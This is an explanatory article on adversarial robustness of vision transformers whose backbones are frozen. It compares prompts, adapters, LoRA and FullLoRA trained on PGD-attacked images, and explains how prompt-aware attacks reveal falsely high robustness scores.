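# Adversarial training of prompt tokens, adapters and LoRA modules inside frozen vision transformers

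## Background: vision transformers, adversarial images and adversarial training

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and processing them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Like other image classifiers, it can be made to misclassify an image it would otherwise get right if an attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images and ordinarily updates every weight.

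Newer work starts from a pretrained vision transformer, keeps all or nearly all of its weights fixed, and trains only small added modules on adversarial images. These modules are prompt tokens (extra vectors that join those of the image), adapters (small two-layer networks inside the transformer's layers) or LoRA modules (compact corrections to existing weight matrices). Researchers still disagree about how much robustness this approach gives up and how much that depends on where in the network the modules sit.

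### One image through a ViT-B

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies an almost unmodified language transformer to images. The robustness studies most often use ViT-Base (ViT-B), the smallest of the paper's three versions.

A vision transformer with a patch size of 16 × 16 pixels cuts a 224 × 224 colour image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each containing 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours). The first layer, the patch embedding, multiplies each patch by the same trained matrix to produce a token, a vector that in ViT-B also has 768 entries. The network then puts a trained vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence and adds a position embedding to every token, because otherwise nothing would mark where in the image a patch came from.

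The 197 tokens pass through 12 transformer layers. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

In multi-head self-attention (MSA), three matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value is added to the first token's output. ViT-B does this in 12 parallel heads, and a fourth matrix combines their results. The MLP, or feed-forward network, processes each token separately. It expands the token from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinearity and reduces it to 768 again. Layer normalization (LN) subtracts the mean of a token's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a trained scale and adds a trained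 bias. The terms after the plus signs are the unchanged old tokens, so each block only adds a correction to them. After the last layer, a classification head, which is a single matrix, turns the class token into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

Nearly all the weights are in the 12 layers. Each layer has about 2.4 million in attention (four matrices of 768 × 768) and about 4.7 million in the feed-forward network, for a total of roughly 85 million across all layers. The patch embedding and classification head are much smaller. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, shrank the patches to 4 × 4 pixels for the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. At that size, the patch embedding has about 37,000 weights and a ten-class head has fewer than 8,000. The patch embedding still matters under attack because every altered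 pixel enters the network through it.

### Adversarial examples

Suppose the network classifies an image $x$ correctly as class $y$. An adversarial example is a second image $x'$, close to $x$, that the network gets wrong. In the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, with $g_k$ for the score of class $k$ and the usual way of measuring distance,

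$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d .$$

The norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius, limits each value separately. Most of these studies set it to 8/255. On the scale from 0 to 255, this lets a pixel value of 100 move anywhere between 92 and 108, and a value of 3 anywhere between 0 and 11. Each change is small, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in the direction that most harms the model's prediction.

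The standard way to find those directions is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights and $L$ for the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising a pixel value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only this sign, and moves each value up or down by the step size $\alpha$ to increase the loss, even though the "D" stands for "descent". The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit. For example, with a step of 2/255, a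 pixel at 100 whose gradient stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. PGD-20 means 20 such steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

Adversarial images can reduce the accuracy of an undefended ViT to almost zero. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a ViT-B that had normal training on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly, was 98.65%. Its robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack at a stated radius, was 0.00% under PGD-20 at 8/255. Robust accuracy was also 0.00% on three other datasets, and 0.20% on a fifth, or one test image out of 500.

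In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) compared normally trained networks and found ViTs more robust than convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. They attributed the difference to ViTs relying less on fine, high-frequency patterns. Mo and colleagues point out that the advantage in such studies appears at small perturbation radii, like 0.001, and that at the radii in common use, such as 4/255 (about 0.016), a ViT needs adversarial training as much as any other network.

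### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attack is the inner maximization, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the radius that raises the loss most. Training is the outer minimization, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates the solution with PGD.

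In each training step, the program draws a batch of images and runs PGD on each image with the weights held fixed, typically for ten steps. Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass to the pixels. The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images and their original labels, and updates the weights once. For the next batch, the attack starts afresh against the updated network. With ten PGD steps, one update takes about eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one of each in normal training, which is why the method is known for requiring a lot of computation.

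Adversarial training of ViTs depends heavily on the initial weights. Mo and colleagues found that a ViT-B trained from random weights reached only near 30% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images themselves. Starting from weights with normal pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, raised the final robust accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average. Pretraining on a set more than ten times larger gave no further improvement. So weights trained only on clean images already hold much of what a robust classifier needs, even though their robust accuracy is zero without adversarial training. This is probably the best reason to think that a frozen backbone (the fixed pretrained network) could be a workable base.

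Making a classifier more robust usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack and images that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Their toy example shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct label flips every $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can change its answer on all of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

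From this analysis came TRADES, a training loss that adds the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image to a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean image and for the attacked one:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')).$$

Here $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, and KL measures how much two such vectors differ. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to robustness and less to clean accuracy.

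Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) proposed MART in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. MART applies a strengthened cross-entropy to the attacked image and multiplies the same KL penalty by $1 - p_y(x)$, which gives the penalty the most weight on images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The idea came from an experiment in which leaving the misclassified 13% of the training images unperturbed sharply reduced the final robustness, while leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed barely changed it.

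### Why PGD-20 and AutoAttack give different figures

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of the images where that one failed. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggested that accuracy under PGD was close to the true figure, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

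Croce and Hein showed that this trust was often misplaced. PGD's weaknesses include its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and can round to exactly zero on a computer, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its predictions. On one published defence, robust accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under their full test.

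AutoAttack tests robustness with a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries to the network. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For 48 of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten points. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a sound defence, robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

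A moderate difference between the two figures is therefore normal, but a large one suggests that the defence has only disrupted the gradients. AutoAttack has since become widely used. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, reports accuracy under it, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test. The step size in PGD-20 also varies between studies. Mo and colleagues use steps of 2/255 and Yuan and colleagues use steps of 1/255, so comparisons are safest within one study and under one attack.

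### The datasets

Adversarial training is slow, so most of the evidence comes from small image collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same numbers and the same image size, but 100 classes.
- TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels, in 200 classes.
- Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with 10 classes, about 13,000 training images and, in the version that Yuan and colleagues used, 500 test images.
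- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

With 500 test images, a robust accuracy around 65% on Imagenette has a standard error of about two points, compared with half a point on CIFAR-10, so small differences between methods on Imagenette mean little. Imagenette also overlaps with the ImageNet data on which most backbones were pretrained. Mo and colleagues chose an older release because the newer one reshuffles the images, which puts some of the pretraining images into the test set.

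### Why freeze the backbone

The main argument for training only small modules is that it saves storage. Full adversarial fine-tuning, which trains every weight of the pretrained model on adversarial examples, produces a complete new network for each task. Yuan and colleagues count 85.15 million weights for a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, about 340 megabytes at four bytes per weight, and 4.85 million for their own modules, about 19 megabytes. Ten tasks would take 3.4 gigabytes as ten full networks, but about 530 megabytes as one shared backbone with ten sets of modules. For a single task there is no saving, since the modules are stored in addition to the backbone.

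Freezing weights reduces training time much less than it reduces the number of trainable weights. The modules of Yuan and colleagues had under 6% of the trainable weights of full fine-tuning but took about 75% as many hours to train. PGD accounts for most of the computation in each training step, and it must backpropagate through the whole network to the pixels whether or not the weights are frozen. Freezing alone also does not remove another drawback of conventional adversarial training described in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024), the need for a separate run for each type of attack.

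Training only small modules may also make a network less robust than training all of it. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, because the decision boundary has to be more complicated. A model with a frozen backbone keeps its full size, but training can change only a few per cent of the weights to reshape that boundary. Full adversarial fine-tuning can change all of them, so papers on module methods, up to and including *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), use it as the baseline. Module methods could still turn out more robust, since training fewer weights may limit overfitting to the attacked training images.

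## How the modules are built and trained

Because the backbone is frozen, training changes only the parameters added to it. Researchers first developed prompts, adapters and LoRA modules to adapt large pretrained models, mostly language models, to new tasks with clean data. Robustness researchers made few changes to these designs and trained them on attacked images. The parameter counts below are for ViT-B, which has 12 layers and a width of 768.

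### Prompt tokens

Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, brought prompts to vision transformers. The simpler of their two designs trains $p$ vectors of 768 numbers each and puts them into the sequence once, before the first layer. If $c$ stands for the class token, $E$ for the image tokens, $P$ for the prompts and $L_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, the first layer computes

$$[c_1, Z_1, E_1] = L_1([c_0, P, E_0]),$$

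and the later layers treat the processed prompts $Z_1$ like any other tokens. These are input-layer prompts. They enter after the position embeddings and have none of their own, so their order makes no difference. Every image gets the same prompts, and an attacker who can alter only pixels cannot alter them. From the first layer on, however, the prompt positions also attend to the image, so a perturbation can reach them indirectly.

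Using $p$ prompts adds $p \times 768$ trained parameters, or 73,728 for 96 prompts. A new ten-class head has 768 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 7,690 parameters, which brings the total to 81,418. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) reports the same total, rounded to 81K, for this configuration. The prompts also make the network slower. With 196 patches and a class token, adding 96 prompts lengthens the sequence from 197 to 293 tokens. The matrix multiplications that process each token separately then take about 1.5 times as much computation, and matching queries with keys takes about 2.2 times as much.

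The second design of Jia and colleagues supplies new prompts to every layer:

$$[c_\ell, \_, E_\ell] = L_\ell([c_{\ell-1}, P_{\ell-1}, E_{\ell-1}]).$$

Between layers, the network replaces the outputs at the prompt positions with the next layer's prompts. With $p$ prompts in each of 12 layers and 768 values per prompt, this takes $12 \times p \times 768$ parameters. Fifty prompts per layer take 460,800 parameters, compared with 38,400 for fifty prompts at the input alone.

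Every-layer prompts can also enter through attention without joining the sequence. This version comes from prefix tuning, a method for language models. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes it as optimizing additional keys and values inside attention. During training a small auxiliary network produces these vectors, and afterwards only the vectors need to be stored. In one attention head, a token with query $q$ then receives

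$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q\,[P_K; K]^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right)[P_V; V],$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of the ordinary tokens, $P_K$ and $P_V$ hold those of the prompts, and 64 is the width of one head. The prompts have no queries, so the layer still puts out 197 tokens. Eskandar and colleagues use this version for their every-layer prompts.

The two versions work in similar ways. In the design that inserts tokens, a prompt can affect the image tokens only through its key and its value, because the network discards the outputs at the prompt positions and the feed-forward network processes each token separately. The frozen matrices compute both the key and the value from one trained vector, whereas prefix tuning can set them independently but needs twice as many parameters. In the formula of Eskandar and colleagues, each prompt has a single vector of 768 numbers per layer.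 Eight prompts in each of the 12 layers therefore need 73,728 parameters, the same as 96 prompts at the input, so researchers can vary the position of the prompts while holding the parameter count constant.

It helps to split the attention formula into two parts. Let $g$ be the share of a token's attention that goes to the prompts. The output is then

$$(1-g)\,\mathrm{Attn}(q, K, V) + g\,\mathrm{Attn}(q, P_K, P_V).$$

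The first term is what the frozen layer would have computed without prompts, scaled down, and the second is a correction. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derives an alternative form of prefix tuning to show how close prefix tuning is to an adapter. With eight value vectors, the correction a head adds can only be a weighted average of those eight, whatever the image shows. The weights and $g$ both depend on $q$, so an attack on the pixels can still change how strongly the prompts act.

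Adding a prompt always takes some attention away from the image, from the first training step, because the softmax gives every key a positive weight, even a key made entirely of zeros. Jia and colleagues initialize their prompts with the Xavier uniform scheme, which draws values evenly from an interval around zero. The loss of attention to the image may be part of why prompts can be hard to train. *AdaptFormer* (2022) reports that on one video dataset, using clean data, training was stable with up to four prompts but collapsed at about the tenth epoch (pass through the training data) with eight or more.

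The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) also covers methods in which a small network generates different prompts for each image. With such a network, an attacker could alter the prompts by changing the image's pixels, which is impossible when the prompts are fixed.

### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, designed the bottleneck adapter for BERT, a language transformer. It takes a token's vector $h$ and computes

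$$h + W_{\mathrm{up}}\, s(W_{\mathrm{down}} h),$$

leaving out the biases. $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ reduces the 768 numbers to a smaller number $m$, the inner width. The nonlinearity $s$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ expands the result to 768 numbers again. In effect, an adapter with an inner width of 64 measures 64 features of the token and, for each one that comes out positive, adds a trained vector in proportion to it.

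With a bottleneck width of 64 and a token width of 768, an adapter's two matrices have 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 weights, and the biases add 64 + 768 = 832, for 99,136 parameters in total. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network, both before the residual connection adds back the input. ViT-B has 12 layers, so this design uses 24 adapters with 2,379,264 parameters.

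Both matrices start near zero, so each adapter at first passes $h$ on almost unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues found that training could fail if the adapters started too far from this. *AdaptFormer* gives the same warning and starts with random values in $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ and zeros in $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ and the biases, so its adapters have no effect at first. It places one adapter in each layer, beside the frozen feed-forward network instead of after it. Both process the same tokens, and the layer multiplies the adapter's output by a constant before adding it to the network's. With an inner width of 64, the adapters have about 1.19 million parameters in total.

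Adapters stay in the network as extra steps after training because they contain a nonlinearity. Without the nonlinearity, an adapter would only multiply $h$ by the fixed matrix $I + W_{\mathrm{up}} W_{\mathrm{down}}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and one could multiply that matrix into the weight matrix just before it and remove the adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured the extra running time on GPT-2 medium, a language model. Adapters added 2 to 3% for batches of 32 texts, but 21 to 30% for one short text at a time, because the processor has to finish each small step before it begins the next.

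### LoRA

LoRA leaves out the nonlinearity. For a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs, Hu and colleagues replace $Wx$ by

$$Wx + BAx,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $r$, the rank, is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. With rank 1, $A$ is a single row that measures one feature of the token $x$, and $B$ is a single column that the module adds in proportion to that feature. With rank 32 there are 32 such pairs. Hu and colleagues also multiply $BAx$ by $\alpha/r$, with $\alpha$ a constant, which reduces the need to readjust other settings when the rank changes.

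$A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so $BA$ is zero and the network begins exactly as the pretrained one. Setting both to zero would prevent any learning. If $u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for one token are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = u\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^\top u\, x^\top .$$

The gradient for each of $A$ and $B$ has the other matrix as a factor, so if both started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and neither matrix would train. When $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, the first update changes only $B$, and both can change from the second update on.

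A module has $r(k+d)$ parameters. On a 768 × 768 attention matrix, rank 32 gives 32 × 1,536 = 49,152, about 8% of the matrix's own 589,824 weights. On either feed-forward matrix, which connects 768 numbers with 3,072, it gives 32 × 3,840 = 122,880, or about 5%. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices in their language models and froze the feed-forward networks. Yuan and colleagues, who use LoRA as a baseline for adversarial training, put modules on the query, key and value matrices and on both feed-forward matrices. This comes to

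$$3 \times 49{,}152 + 2 \times 122{,}880 = 393{,}216$$

parameters per layer and 4,718,592 in all 12 layers, which is the 4.72 million that they report. The fourth attention matrix, which combines the heads, has no module.

After training, $W + BA$ can be stored in place of $W$ because the two matrices are the same size. The network then takes no longer to run than the original, and subtracting $BA$ restores the pretrained weights. However, the correction is linear and confined to $r$ directions. Hu and colleagues based the design on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task changes its weights mainly along a few directions. Their evidence came from language tasks with clean text, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of adversarial training.

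### LNLoRA and FullLoRA

Yuan and colleagues modified LoRA for adversarial training by putting a trainable layer normalization in front of it:

$$Wx + BA\,\mathrm{LN}(x), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x) = a \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + b .$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's entries, $a$ and $b$ are the trained scale and bias, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They call the module LNLoRA. They added the normalization after finding that the weights of normally and adversarially trained networks differ most clearly in the scales and biases of layer normalization. The frozen normalization layers stay in place, and only the path through $A$ and $B$ uses the new one. If $B$ starts at zero, as in ordinary LoRA, the module again has no effect at first.

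LNLoRA cannot disappear into $W$ after training, and writing out the correction makes the reason visible:

$$BA\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, BA\,\mathrm{diag}(a)\,\big(x - \mu(x)\mathbf{1}\big) + BAb .$$

The module must stay in the network as a separate computation, as an adapter does, because it divides by $\sigma(x)$. This value differs from token to token, so no single matrix gives the right correction for all of them. The other operations don't have this problem. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $a$ are linear, so a fixed matrix could perform both, and the constant $BAb$ could be added to the layer's bias. Yuan and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which is consistent with their training times of 8.38 hours with the normalization and 8.23 hours without it.

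The complete design, FullLoRA, puts LNLoRA modules on the patch embedding and the classification head as well as on the five matrices of each layer. At rank 32 it has 4.85 million trainable parameters, compared with 4.77 million without the normalizations. Giving every module its own normalization would add about 0.15 million parameters instead of the reported 0.08 million, so some modules probably share one or have none. The total grows almost in proportion to the rank, from 1.27 million at rank 8 to 9.62 million at rank 64.

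The rank of FullLoRA's modules is a tight restriction inside the transformer layers, but not at the two ends of the network. The head for CIFAR-10 has ten outputs, so no change to its weight matrix can have a rank above 10, and a rank-32 module can represent every possible change. That module has 32 × (768 + 10) = 24,896 parameters, about three times as many as the head itself. The patch embedding for 4 × 4 patches has 48 inputs, and a rank-32 module there has 26,112 parameters, compared with 37,632 in the layer itself.

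Yuan and colleagues also compare FullLoRA with two methods that others developed for clean data, UniPELT and Aurora. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) describes UniPELT as a combination of LoRA on the query and value matrices, prefix tuning, and an adapter after the feed-forward network, each with a trained gate that sets its strength. Wang, Yang and colleagues designed Aurora for image-text models in *Parameter-efficient Tuning of Large-scale Multimodal Foundation Model* (2023). It builds the updates of all attention matrices from one shared set of vectors.

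The sizes at which researchers typically use these modules are far apart:

| Modules in ViT-B | Trainable parameters, without a separately trained head | Share of the 85.15 million in the full network |
|---|---|---|
| 96 input-layer prompts | 73,728 | 0.09% |
| Aurora | 0.09 million | 0.1% |
| 50 prompts in every layer | 460,800 | 0.5% |
| Adapters of inner width 64, two per layer | 2,379,264 | 2.8% |
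| LoRA, rank 32, five matrices per layer | 4,718,592 | 5.5% |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.85 million | 5.7% |
| UniPELT | 11.42 million | 13.4% |

Comparing prompts with LoRA at such settings therefore partly means comparing a small number of parameters with a large one. The parameter counts are hard to match because even at rank 1, LoRA on the same five matrices has 147,456 parameters, twice as many as 96 prompts. Every-layer prompts would need 512 prompts per layer to reach the size of rank-32 LoRA, which is more than twice the number of tokens in the image.

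### One training step

The training loop is almost the same for all the modules. In outline, with PGD as the attack and cross-entropy as the loss, one step runs as follows:

```
input: images x with labels y, radius eps, step size alpha, k attack steps

# 1. Attack the complete model. No weights change here.
x_adv = x + random noise within eps, clipped to [0, 1]
repeat k times:
    loss  = cross_entropy(model(x_adv; backbone, modules, head), y)
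    grad  = gradient of loss with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(grad)
    x_adv = nearest image within eps of x and within [0, 1]

# 2. Update only the modules and the head.
loss = cross_entropy(model(x_adv; backbone, modules, head), y)
grad = gradient of loss with respect to modules and head
modules, head = optimizer_step(modules, head, grad)
# The backbone keeps its pretrained weights.
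```

Yuan and colleagues follow this outline with ten attack steps and train only on attacked images. Using TRADES or MART changes only the loss, which then also compares the outputs for clean and attacked images.

The attack has to run on the complete model with its current modules, because prompts, adapters and LoRA updates all change the function that the network computes and therefore which pixel changes raise the loss. Eskandar and colleagues include the prompts $\theta_p$ in their attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes $L(f(\theta_p, x+\delta), y)$. An attack on $f(x+\delta)$, the backbone without its prompts, targets a different network, and training against it can produce misleadingly high robust accuracy.

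The weight update, like the attack, needs gradients that pass through the frozen layers. Suppose that $m_3$ is a module in layer 3 and $z_\ell$ stands for the tokens after layer $\ell$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_3} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{12}} \cdot \frac{\partial z_{12}}{\partial z_{11}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_4}{\partial z_3} \cdot \frac{\partial z_3}{\partial m_3} .$$

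Every factor from $\partial z_{12}/\partial z_{11}$ to $\partial z_4/\partial z_3$ depends on the frozen weights of a later layer. The program therefore has to leave the backbone's weights unchanged but still backpropagate through them. Switching off gradients for the backbone altogether, a common way to save time when only the head needs training, would leave the attack without the gradient it needs.

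By a rough count, freezing the transformer saves only about 4% of the computation when the attack uses ten PGD steps. If one forward pass is one unit of work, sending gradients back through the layers takes about one more unit, and computing the gradients of all the weights takes about another. Each PGD step needs only the first two, so ten steps take 20 units. The weight update then takes three units in full adversarial fine-tuning and a little over two if only the modules change, which brings the totals to 23 and about 22. Yuan and colleagues saved more, about a quarter of the training time, possibly because their code for full fine-tuning also computes the weight gradients during the ten attack steps, even though the attack doesn't need them. That would raise the total for full fine-tuning to 33 units.

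Eskandar and colleagues report that prompts saved no training time. Adversarially training prompts in every layer took 15 hours for 20 epochs, while full adversarial fine-tuning took 11 hours for 40. They note that prompts slightly increase the computation in each pass, but this can't explain epochs that take more than twice as long, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way.

Training fewer weights saves memory, because Adam, a widely used optimizer, stores two extra numbers for each weight it trains. At four bytes per number, these take up about 680 megabytes for all of ViT-B and about 39 megabytes for FullLoRA. The saving matters more for very large models. Hu and colleagues reduced the memory for training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

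Modules also need their own learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each weight update. Yuan and colleagues use 0.1 for full fine-tuning, 0.5 for UniPELT and 5 for LoRA and FullLoRA, all with the same type of optimizer. For prompts, Jia and colleagues searched base rates from 0.05 to 50, and up to 1,000 on some tasks. Training a pretrained network's own weights at rates this high would normally ruin it. A study that trained modules at the rate suited to full fine-tuning would probably underestimate them.

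### What else changes besides the modules

Few studies keep the whole pretrained network fixed. The head is the most common exception, because the pretrained head has outputs for the wrong classes. Jia and colleagues train a new linear head together with their prompts. Houlsby and colleagues train a new final layer together with their adapters. They also train new scales and biases for layer normalization, which would total 36,864 parameters across the 12 layers of ViT-B.

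The patch embedding is a more consequential exception. Eskandar and colleagues train it in their main experiments. They argue that prompts, which enter after it, leave the mapping from pixels to tokens as vulnerable as before. Their main configuration has 820K trainable parameters, about 1% of the network, or 230K without the patch embedding. The difference of 590K matches the size of a patch embedding for 16 × 16 patches, which has 768 × 768 weights and 768 biases, or 590,592 parameters. This original backbone layer therefore accounts for about 72% of the parameters trained in their prompt tuning.

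FullLoRA keeps the original patch embedding and head but adds modules to both, and these modules can change the two layers almost freely. In both designs, training can therefore adjust the patch embedding, through which every perturbation enters the network. If either design is more robust than plain prompts or plain LoRA, some of the gain may come from adjusting this layer rather than from the type of module.

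## Attack tests: when the measured robustness is false

Eskandar and colleagues adversarially trained every-layer prompts and the patch embedding on CIFAR-10. The resulting model classified only 3.04% of the images correctly when they ran PGD-10 through the complete network. They had measured 90.3% with a PGD-10 attack that used the gradient of the frozen network without its prompts. That score was suspicious because the method trained only about 1% of the weights, while full adversarial fine-tuning reached only 53.41% in the same study.

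### Which network the gradient comes from

The network in use after training is $f(\theta_p, x)$, which includes the prompts $\theta_p$. An attacker who follows the gradient of the frozen network alone, $f(x)$, changes the pixels to fool that network instead of the one in use.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens an attack. For small perturbations, the lead of the correct class over its closest rival changes almost linearly with the pixel values. Let $g_i$ be the slope of that lead for pixel value $i$ in the prompted network, and $h_i$ the slope in the frozen one. A single sign step of size $\epsilon$ against the frozen network changes the prompted network's lead by

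$$-\epsilon \sum_i g_i\, \mathrm{sgn}(h_i),$$

whereas a step against the prompted network itself changes it by $-\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Suppose that the slopes $g_i$ are all equally large and that $g_i$ and $h_i$ have the same sign for a share $a$ of the pixel values. The misdirected step then does $2a - 1$ times the damage of the correct one. With 55% agreement that is a tenth, and with 50% it is nothing.

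Eskandar and colleagues therefore put the prompts into the attack:

$$x'_p = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(\theta_p, x + \delta), y).$$

They call this an adaptive attack, the general term for an attack designed around a particular defence. A more specific name is a prompt-aware attack.

The collapse occurred in several configurations. With input-layer prompts and ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy was 87.62% under PGD computed without the prompts and 1.15% under prompt-aware PGD. With every-layer prompts, a trained patch embedding and the TRADES loss, the figures were 89.65% and 3.17%. Robust accuracy with TRADES-trained prompts was also below 4% under prompt-aware PGD on a smaller and a larger vision transformer.

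The 90.3% accuracy under PGD-10 was suspect even without the prompt-aware attack, because a single FGSM step computed on the frozen network lowered the same model's accuracy to 82.49%. Ten small steps should normally find a more harmful perturbation than one large step.

### The ADAPT loss

ADAPT, the method that Eskandar and colleagues propose, uses the prompt-aware attack in training too. Its loss adds an adversarial term to the ordinary loss on the clean image:

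$$L_{\mathrm{ADAPT}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(\theta_p, x), y) + \lambda L_{\mathrm{adv}} .$$

The adversarial term has two alternative forms. ADAPT-CE uses the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and ADAPT-KL uses the divergence between the predictions for the attacked and the clean image:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(\theta_p, x'_p), y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad L_{\mathrm{adv}} = L_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(\theta_p, x'_p), f(\theta_p, x)).$$

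On CIFAR-10, with prompts at every layer and a trained patch embedding, robust accuracy under prompt-aware PGD-10 was 38.27% for ADAPT-CE and 40.21% for ADAPT-KL. Both are still well below full adversarial fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was 79.05% for ADAPT-CE and 68.43% for ADAPT-KL, compared with 94.84% for the prompts whose measured robustness had turned out to be false.

ADAPT-KL is almost the same loss as TRADES. Both add a KL penalty to the cross-entropy on the clean image. They order the two predictions inside the KL term differently, and the attack maximizes cross-entropy in ADAPT but KL divergence in TRADES. Neither difference seems large enough to explain why, with the same modules, prompts trained with TRADES scored 3.17% and those trained with ADAPT-KL scored 40.21%, especially since TRADES worked normally when Eskandar and colleagues used it to fine-tune the full network. The remaining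 difference is whether the training attack included the prompts.

### Two attacks that need no gradient from the model

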